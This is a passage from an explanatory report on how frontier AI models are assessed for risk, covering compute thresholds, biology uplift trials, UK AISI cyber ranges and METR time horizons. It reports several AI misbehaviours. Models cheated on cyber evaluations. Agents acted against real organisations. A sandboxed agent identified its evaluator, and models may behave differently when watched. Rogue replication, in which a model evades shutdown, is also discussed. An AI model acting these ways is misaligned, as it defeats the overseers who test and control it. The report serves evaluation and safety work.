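| C | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Same as B | Published framework, and a report on risk assessments and any outside evaluators |

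A and B would be almost equally capable, yet only B would need a full assessment. The EU rules can reduce this difference in treatment in two ways. The Commission could designate A if it proved unusually capable. If the company already had a stronger model that had passed a full assessment, B would probably count as similarly safe and would not need outside evaluators. The federal framework could apply to all three models or none, depending on their scores on the classified benchmark.

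### Arguments over compute as a first filter

The best argument for using compute is that a developer can calculate it before training starts, as in the example, from the planned size of the model and its training data, whereas a benchmark needs a working model. Poor elicitation and sandbagging also can't affect compute, and two people who count it should get roughly the same answer. Compute doesn't measure danger, but it can still serve as a first filter for which models to test.

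That defence works less well in the EU, where a model that exceeds the threshold goes straight to a full assessment, so including too many models is expensive. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ within a few years. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably do so within months.

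France and Germany want a higher threshold, partly to spare their own companies. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it and giving developers a way to contest the presumption. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. It listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but by April it had not committed to a change.

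Raising the compute threshold would make it miss more models with a given level of ability. Algorithms keep getting more efficient, so reaching that level takes less compute each year. At the 2.8-fold annual improvement that Anthropic once estimated, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations would need only 10²⁴ about two and a quarter years later. The threshold is therefore already too high to catch every model with a given level of ability, even though it is too low to single out the most advanced ones.

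Which error matters more depends on the rule's purpose. The Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, which supports raising the threshold as the frontier advances. But a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon remains dangerous after a better one comes out, especially if its developer has added no safeguards. The drafters suggested that the Commission explore criteria based on capabilities as well as compute. This would address both errors, but the model would have to be tested first, so regulators would no longer know in advance which models to examine.

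The law has a more serious gap for specialised models, for which some companies make exceptions to their own compute thresholds. If a model trained only on genetic sequences cannot do a wide range of tasks, neither the EU's rules for general-purpose models nor SB 53 would apply to it, whatever its size. Lawmakers could set a separate threshold for such models, as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did. The order, which Trump repealed, set a general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

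## Biological risk: benchmark scores compared with trials on people

In biology, cheap screening tests can give very different results from realistic ones. By 2025 the leading models outscored specialists on written questions about laboratory work. But in the largest public laboratory trial, novices with access to such models were no more likely to finish the work than novices with only the internet.

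### How quickly models passed the experts

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. For an expert baseline, the institute gave its private question sets to people with doctorates or equivalent professional experience.

| Test | Experts' average score | When a model first beat the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | 38% | Early 2024 |
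| Troubleshooting biology experiments, in text | 44% | Mid-2024 |
| Troubleshooting from images | 42%, 48% and 64% on three sets | Mid-2025 |

In 2022, models scored about 40% below the experts on the open-ended biology questions. By late 2025, the best models scored about 60% above the experts, earning roughly 61% of the available marks. On text-based troubleshooting, the best models scored almost 90% above the experts, and every frontier model the institute tested beat them.

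Several developers also use the Virology Capabilities Test, on which experts average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. That score is low partly because, in the hardest version, an answer counts only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that Claude rose from below this baseline to comfortably above it within a year. Scores have kept rising since. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's published results, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% and Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger 2026 model, scored 57.4%.

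The test can therefore still distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, but it can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities in any of them. Anthropic called the test saturated in the Claude Opus 4 system card because the previous model had already beaten the experts. By the time of Mythos Preview, Anthropic had stopped reporting the biology tests that Opus 4.5 had saturated.

One written test did not show the same progress. Anthropic asked models 33 questions about biological weapons and set the alarm level at 27 answers at least as good as the experts'. Opus 4 reached 17, while two earlier Claude models had each reached 18. Anthropic considered the test unreliable because its human graders varied.

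### Trials of written work

Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Opus 4 in May 2025 partly because of a trial with people. Groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Biosecurity specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

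The control group averaged 25% ± 13 points, participants with Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42% ± 11. The average score was 2.53 times the control group's with Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Sonnet 4.

Anthropic's threat analysis had concluded that an improvement of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that one of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 was on the acceptable side, but Anthropic thought it was too close to rule out the need for stronger safeguards. Anthropic was right to be cautious, because the groups were small and the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.3 at the extremes of the quoted margins.

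The upper level was also badly matched to the trial. It required a fivefold improvement, but the control group scored 25%, so even a perfect plan would have scored only four times as high. Anthropic gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative, but if that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible, because the largest possible gain was 75.

The UK institute ran a study in which people without a scientific background wrote instructions for a laboratory procedure. Those using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those using the internet alone, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Even the low end of that interval is a substantial effect. The success rate rises by a smaller factor than the odds do. For example, if 20 in 100 people succeeded with the internet alone, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 54 in 100 succeeded with a model,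 which is 2.7 times as many.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found something similar for biology problems solved at a computer. Of its 57 novices, some used several models and others had only the internet. Across eight sets of tasks, the novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat the experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. That comparison may favor the novices, because they had ample time and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

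### 153 novices in a laboratory

Early laboratory trials were small. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people and found no sign that Claude helped. All the participants, including those with only internet access, did surprisingly well at the basic tasks, so hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many experts had assumed. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes another pilot, with participants who had never worked in a biology laboratory.

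Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a much larger trial for the research nonprofit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Anthropic co-sponsored the trial through the Frontier Model Forum. The researchers randomly assigned 77 novices to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers.

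Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks with low-risk materials. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick what they needed from a stock list that included irrelevant items. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

The trial's main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio between the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

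The other results mostly favoured the group using models. It had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. On the core task with the largest gap, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among participants who attended at least 35 sessions. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that using models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

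Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people using models lost some confidence in them, while people without models became more convinced that they were at a disadvantage.

### Why the results can all be true

CSIS points out that the UK study measured writing, while the laboratory trial measured physical work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, suggests that models may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. Results from the laboratory trial may partly explain why. The models could give participants usable step-by-step guidance for routine work, but often recommended the wrong materials on a task that required choosing specific ones. Participants with models submitted their first orders sooner than the others, but their orders were correct about as often.

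The laboratory trial counted only finished work, while Anthropic's graders also gave partial credit, so a plan could earn 63% and still be useless. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, so both groups would have scored zero if Anthropic had counted only plans without them.

Benchmarks also test models without a novice using them, and experts write the questions in technical language that a novice might not know to use. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. In the laboratory, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, although models now beat experts at reading images.

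More practice with models might close some of this gap, but the evidence conflicts. Hong and colleagues found that participants who used models more did no better on the one task with enough successes to compare. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in its internal laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Neither finding establishes whether practice helps, because persistent people may both ask more questions and finish more tasks, while people who are stuck may also ask more.

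The trial also had low statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The models were also no longer the newest when the paper came out on 18 February 2026. The laboratory work had ended on 22 August 2025, and Anthropic had since released Opus 4.6. Most of the trial used models from the time of Opus 4, and participants had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, partly because newer systems connect models to specialised biology software.

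### Trials of 2026 models

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest planning trials to date. Amazon tested an unreleased model with 527 non-experts, who wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks but did not carry out any part of them.

In the biology part, 45 people planned without the model and then revised their work with it, 45 had only the internet, and 49 used the model from the start. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Amazon's researchers had decided in advance that they would count an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and was at least 10% of the scoring scale. It also had to appear both in new plans and in revised ones.

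The model gave no material uplift in biology by this standard. However, experts rated the instruction behind 19% of the model-assisted biology plans as at least equal to an expert's, well above Amazon's warning level of 10%. That share was 69% in the chemical part, where the model also gave no material uplift. The model met the standard only in the radiological part. Amazon added safeguards for that subject, repeated the test, and reported that the model no longer met the standard.

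Anthropic's recent trials use trained biologists instead of novices. Anthropic now applies the safeguards meant for models that could help people with basic training make known weapons, although it says it is hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview has that ability. It is still unclear whether its models could help skilled teams create new and far worse weapons.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran two trials with people who had doctorates in biology. In one, participants wrote detailed laboratory instructions, and those using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5, according to *RSP Evaluations*. Nobody produced a complete set of instructions. Surprisingly, people did worse with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, but differences between small groups of participants could easily explain this. In the other trial, which asked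 for catastrophic scenarios, every plan had critical shortcomings.

Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to probe Mythos Preview and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning that the model would save an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the higher threshold. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups.

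### What a null result shows

People disagree about how reassuring it is when a trial finds no significant effect. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* treats the laboratory result as giving "some confidence" that mid-2025 models did not have a large effect on novices. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites a stricter view from David Krueger, a machine learning professor who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

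Krueger's argument implies that no trial could justify releasing a model without safeguards, which is too strong when the question is narrow and concerns a particular group of people. But a lack of statistical significance is not enough to rule out a danger. The trial's whole confidence interval must also lie below the level that would be worrying. A tiny trial with an interval from 0.2 to 10 would find no significant effect, but it would provide no reassurance.

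The upper end of the laboratory trial's interval is 2.62, just under the 2.8 that Anthropic had considered acceptable. The comparison is rough because Anthropic was scoring plans, while the trial measured how the average novice performed. An attacker might be unusually able or persistent, and would not have to stop after 156 hours. However, the trial provided the laboratory and materials, which an attacker might have to obtain. The result is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not make ordinary novices several times more successful at these tasks, but weak evidence about a determined attacker or a 2026 model.

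Null results can also become outdated. In an experiment with models from the summer of 2023, RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without them. When Anthropic ran a similar trial in 2025, participants who used its models scored much higher than the control group, and Anthropic attributed the change to better models.

Gupta and colleagues corrected for the many comparisons they made, which lowers the chance of a false alarm but makes a real effect easier to miss. They also required both kinds of improvement, although a model that helped only with new plans could still be dangerous. These rules suit a scientist who wants to avoid reporting an effect that isn't there, but they suit a safety test less well because missing a danger is usually the worse mistake. Setting the rules in advance still helped, because it kept Amazon from choosing a convenient standard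 after seeing the scores.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

### Every model, or every so often

Few companies were running such trials in mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. Laboratory trials of every model would be impractical because the 153-person trial took eight weeks in the laboratory and another six months to publish. The Frontier Model Forum has therefore suggested periodic trials, and Active Site plans to repeat its trial as models and users improve. CSIS wants Congress to fund controlled biological facilities and access for independent evaluators.

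Planning trials are much easier to repeat. Anthropic's took two days with small groups, and Amazon retested its model after adding safeguards. But even planning trials may become too slow. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos 5.1, agreed that the model was probably below the higher threshold but said the decision depended too heavily on a few experts. There may have been fewer than ten, and only three assessed chemical weapons. The critique called for more experts, new automated tests and an independent assessment.

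The sensible approach is to run planning trials on each major model and laboratory trials periodically for the field as a whole. Developers would then need a way to apply the last laboratory result to a new model, and the 153-person trial is of little use for this. Its participants could switch freely among three companies' models, as a real novice would, so the trial measured the combined effect of the leading models of the time. It could not show how much more help a novice gets from a model that scores 57% on a virology test than from one that scores 48%.

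## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests: from single tasks to simulated networks

A realistic biology trial takes volunteers, a laboratory and several weeks, but cyber testers can simulate an attack on a company's network entirely in software and test one model after another in it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in April 2026, describes how the institute began in 2023 by questioning chatbots, moved on to capture-the-flag tasks, and then built cyber ranges that simulate a whole attack.

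### Capture-the-flag tasks

A program can grade a capture-the-flag task by checking whether the model found the hidden text, so testers can run thousands of attempts without reading them all. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, institute staff member Ghanem (2025) explained that speed matters because the institute often gets only a short time with a model before release.

AISI has 96 of these tasks, which it sorts by how much experience a person would typically need to solve them. It uses 70 of them to compare new models with old ones, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

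| Level | Typical experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, but little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

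The institute adapted some of its tasks from public competitions and commissioned others. Public tasks already have a human baseline, because hundreds of people may have tried them, but competitors also post their solutions online, and a model may have seen them in training. Commissioned tasks avoid that problem and can match the threats the institute worries about, but the institute has to find people to attempt them to get a human baseline.

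Ghanem's main complaint was that these tasks leave out most of what makes a real attack hard. They usually run on Linux servers, while company networks are full of Windows machines. The target is at most a handful of machines that can all reach one another, so a quick scan shows the solver everything. There are few false leads. The task ends when the solver finds the text, whereas a real thief would still have to get the data out. Very few tasks include good monitoring software, although Ghanem said a model's ability to avoid it was probably the first thing to check.

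The puzzles also rarely include the tedious parts of an attack, such as spending hours mapping a network, because people who solve puzzles for fun don't want to do that work. But Ghanem thought this kind of work was probably among the bottlenecks most worth measuring, since a model may be much better or worse at it than a person.

### How the institute builds a range

Most of the published range results come from The Last Ones, which simulates a small company's network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and must take over the whole network. This requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The steps fall under nine milestones, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A model that stalls halfway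 through the steps scores 16, while a capture-the-flag task would give it no credit for partial progress. Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

The institute runs many of its tests with Inspect, software it built and made open source in 2024. Inspect handles the prompts, the model's tools and the grading. In a typical agent test, the model sends a command, and Inspect runs it in a sandbox, which is a container or virtual machine. Inspect then returns the output to the model, which uses it for the next step. In August 2025 the institute added a sandboxing toolkit meant for testing agents safely and at scale.

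In early 2025, Ghanem described Inspect's ready-made sandboxes as mostly simple networks of containers. A container is a sealed-off space that shares the core of its host's operating system. It starts quickly and uses few computing resources, but a Linux host can't readily provide a Windows container. The institute considered adding software to imitate firewalls between containers, but decided that this would still leave problems with other operating systems and realistic monitoring.

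The institute chose virtual machines rather than containers for its ranges. A virtual machine imitates an entire computer and has its own operating system. The builders can mix Windows and Linux, divide the network as a real company would, and install ordinary software with known flaws fairly safely. This takes more work than setting up a few containers but gives them much more control. In March 2026, the institute also published a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of containers.

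Some tools generate ranges automatically by combining flaws from a stock list. Ghanem thought these tools were bad at producing a network that makes sense as a whole, for example one where a document on one machine reveals how another part of the network is arranged. People have to design that by hand, and those with the skills are mostly busy defending real networks. The institute had help from the security company SpecterOps, and *Cyber Ranges for AI*, published by SpecterOps, quotes the institute thanking the company for designing and building the ranges behind its research.

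AISI allowed internet access by default in its cyber tests, with the developers' cyber filters turned off, until a July 2026 incident in which agents acted against real people and organisations.

A model cut off from the internet can still learn where it is. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, blocked outside access except to language models, and told it to find out what it could. OpenClaw identified the institute by name, worked out the full name of the person running it, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can tell it is on a government tester's computer may behave differently, so the people who build a sandbox also need to consider what information it reveals.

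The institute gives the model access to the network and tells it to attack. The tests skip the initial break-in because attackers have many ways to get in, including tricking an employee, and the researchers are more interested in what a model can do once inside. To measure task length, the institute used only a simple agent scaffold (the software through which a model uses tools and keeps track of its work). A better scaffold would probably raise the scores.

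Each attempt at a range is limited to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At list prices, a full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A fixed budget allows a fair comparison between models but doesn't show the most they can do. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit.

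If no model solves a task, it may be too hard or it may be broken. A person who solves it shows that it works and how long it takes. The institute has timed experts on more than a third of its narrow (self-contained) tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. The Last Ones, a simulated network, was designed with a route to full control, so in principle it can be solved.

A transcript records what the model tried and what happened. Testers can use an automatic grader to summarise where a model got stuck, which is the only practical way to review hundreds of long runs. The institute has released two open-source tools, Inspect Scout and Transect, to help with this work. Testers can also use transcripts to find false successes. In July 2026 the institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

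Leftovers from an earlier run can also inflate a score. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model using progress that another model had already made against the same target. To compare models fairly, testers therefore have to restore the network between attempts.

### The doubling time of task length

Scores on a fixed set of tasks are hard to compare over several years, because old models score near zero and new ones near 100%. The institute therefore also estimates a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, explains the method.

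The researchers first give each narrow task a length, the time a human expert would need to complete it. They run a model on all the tasks and use its success rates to estimate the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this length was 16 minutes. They then fit an exponential curve to the results of the strongest models at each date to calculate how long this length takes to double.

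In November 2025 the institute estimated the doubling time at 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not say whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because the tasks had become too easy. Only six of them take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI can no longer tell from the data how long a task would have to be before the model started to fail.

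The institute deliberately limited the test behind these figures to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that cap, the strongest models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest tasks under the cap, and it solved the sixth on every attempt without the cap. The cap is reasonable for measuring a trend but bad for finding a model's limits, because a tester trying to rule out a dangerous ability would have wrongly counted the sixth task as beyond GPT-5.5.

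The direction of the trend is well established, but the institute acknowledges several other sources of error in its estimate of the rate. Different experts might have been faster or slower, few people have been timed on the longest tasks, and the curve is based on a small number of models. When the institute left out one model at a time, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's separate data on software tasks gave a similar figure of 4.2 months.

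### How far models get through the ranges

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. Four closed models had finished it by July, when the institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the Chinese model Kimi K3. The results in this table come from the April report and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which does not name the leading US models.

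| Model | Average progress, out of 32 steps | Full takeovers in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, as first tested | 22 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Leading US models by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

Kimi K3 got only one step further than Opus 4.6 on average. It also completed one takeover in ten attempts, while Opus 4.6 completed none in ten, but that difference could easily be luck, so the averages are more informative than the takeovers.

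A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. That difference alone could be chance, but the newer version also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The institute noted that its estimate of the best systems' abilities can change when it tests a later version of the same model. This matters for developers who test an early version and release a later one.

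The first version failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, before reaching the industrial part of the range. Its score therefore gave very little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment, so testers also need to look at where a model stops.

After Mythos Preview, the institute built harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest so far is Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a route through it. This makes it a better test, because the model has to find an unplanned weakness. It also meant that the range might not be solvable, so a series of failures would have been hard to interpret.

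EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while its successor GPT-6 Astra completed 11 and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in all 12. A model with a true success rate of 75% would do that only about 3% of the time, so this is much firmer evidence of reliability than 3 successes out of 10.

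GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A setup error gave the model a head start, so these figures probably make the attack look somewhat easier than it was. The National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience now, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

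### Whether the simple tasks work as a screen

The institute's reports on Mythos Preview and on models with downloadable weights give results for both narrow tasks and ranges. They mention no score that a model had to reach on the tasks before it was run on a range, and the institute does not describe its testing as staged in that strict sense. It developed the narrow tasks first and built harder tests when models outgrew the old ones.

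AISI does select models before testing them, using a broader criterion. In 2024 it said it had focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing systems in general ability. For its July 2026 comparison, it picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it was released.

That comparison gives some idea of how well the narrow tasks would work as a screen. Two models would have looked more dangerous after the tasks than after the range, The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on the tasks but only matched the older Opus 4.5 on the range. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the tasks but fell behind the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the range.

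This is the better kind of mistake for a screening test. But two models are too few to establish a rule, and the institute treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. The institute also can't tell from the scores alone why a model stalls on a range. The model may lack the skill for a particular step, or it may have the skill but lose track of a long plan.

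Like the biology benchmarks, these tasks are also close to saturation, since the best models solve nearly all of the longest ones.

### What a range still lacks

The Last Ones has no security staff trying to stop the attack and none of the usual defensive software. Models are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The institute concluded from the Mythos Preview result that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. Zero Energy is closer to a well-defended network because it has stronger controls, but it still has no security team watching.

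A model can scan every machine, guess passwords and retry failed attacks for hours if nobody is monitoring the network. With monitoring, the same behaviour might get it removed from the network at the second step, even if it would have done well on the other 30. Evaluators can't correct for this by subtracting a few points from the score, since the model might also behave more carefully if it had a reason to.

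*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of ranges from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, includes defences on the machines under attack. The lab's researchers found in June 2026 that the leading models could alter their attacks to get past some of those defences, but they still left warning signs, missed less obvious ways in and varied a lot from one run to the next. This finding predates GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't establish how the newest models would do. RAND has called for cyber tests with active defenders, and the institute said in April that it planned ranges with monitoring and live incident response.

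In early 2025 the institute's ranges also had no ordinary users, so a model that got inside had nobody to deceive, which ruled out a common method of attack. If all the activity on a network comes from the attacker, any alarm is a true one, whereas real security staff have to pick out an intruder from thousands of employees doing their jobs. Adding a monitor without adding simulated users could therefore make a model look easier to catch than it would be on a real network.

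A range can overstate the threat from a model because it leaves out defenders, or understate it because the model has a fixed budget and no human help. A criminal could spend more on one target or spread the same money over many. At around $85 a run, someone looking for any weakly defended company could afford to fail most of the time, so a success rate of 3 in 10 would be more than enough.

The institute also stresses that it tested the strongest closed models with their cyber safeguards off, so its results don't show how the public versions will behave. That caveat doesn't apply to open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported that an open-weight model from China matched Anthropic's June model on three new ranges with stronger security. Neither model completed the institute's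 hardest range.

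## METR's autonomy tests: task length, cheating and scores that mislead

METR, a research nonprofit that grew out of the Alignment Research Center, introduced the time horizon in March 2025, before the UK institute applied the idea to hacking. METR uses the measure to estimate how much AI models can do by themselves, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. The scores have become hard to interpret because the best models now finish nearly all of the older tasks, sometimes by cheating.

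### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's main figure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it predicts a model will succeed half the time. The UK institute's horizons are for 80% reliability. Both measure task length by the time a skilled person needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the model is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes.

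METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. The professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. They have about five years' experience on average but are new to the project, so a two-hour task would take a new employee roughly two hours. Someone who already knew the code might be much faster.

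The model then attempts each task several times, now usually six, and METR fits a curve to its success rates. In the version that METR (2026) set out in March, the probability of success on a task of length *t* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

For example, if a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks, the curve through those two points has a 50% horizon of four hours and a β of 1. It predicts success on 67% of two-hour tasks and 50% of four-hour tasks. The model's 80% horizon is one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. A model with the same 50% horizon but a β of 0.5 would have an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

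A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length may succeed every time on some tasks of that length and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR has found similar growth in horizons in fields other than software, but the horizons themselves are very different, so a score on these tasks is weak evidence of how long a job the model could do in other fields.

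### From a time horizon to a judgement about risk

In November 2025, METR used the time horizon to argue that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not pose a danger of speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold or of rogue replication. In rogue replication, a model gets the resources it needs to run independently and avoids being shut down.

The model's horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes (95% confidence interval: 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes). Both dangers could arise inside a company before release, so METR also considered what OpenAI might build in the next six months. It extrapolated the past trend on pessimistic assumptions, including that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days earlier. The worst case was a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR adopted 20 hours as a cautious upper bound.

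METR argued that even a model with a 20-hour time horizon would not be capable enough to speed up research tenfold or carry out rogue replication. It would still fail at least half the time on software projects that take an expert more than 20 hours, and it would probably reach 80% success only on tasks of about five hours or less. To speed up research tenfold, it would have to work with almost no supervision, because checking code in detail often takes more than a tenth of the time it takes to write. Rogue replication would require even more reliability, since people would be trying to find the model and stop it. METR had also seen agents make catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine, even though they could solve hour-long programming tasks.

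This is a good rule-out argument if the trend holds and benchmarks overstate practical ability, as METR believed. But there was less room for error than the 20-hour figure suggests. By March 2026, METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, although it had changed its set of tasks by then.

The argument also relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR did not verify, including one that the company had not trained the model to hide its reasoning. METR takes no payment for this work, but OpenAI had the right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

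### The current trend and the problem of saturation

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. From 2019 to early 2025, they had doubled about every seven months. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The longest horizons have passed the upper bound in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, so that report's argument no longer covers the strongest models.

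The models did worse when success depended on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks therefore does not by itself show that a model can replace a researcher.

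METR needed the new tasks because models had nearly saturated the old ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes 228 tasks, only 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. None takes more than 30 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

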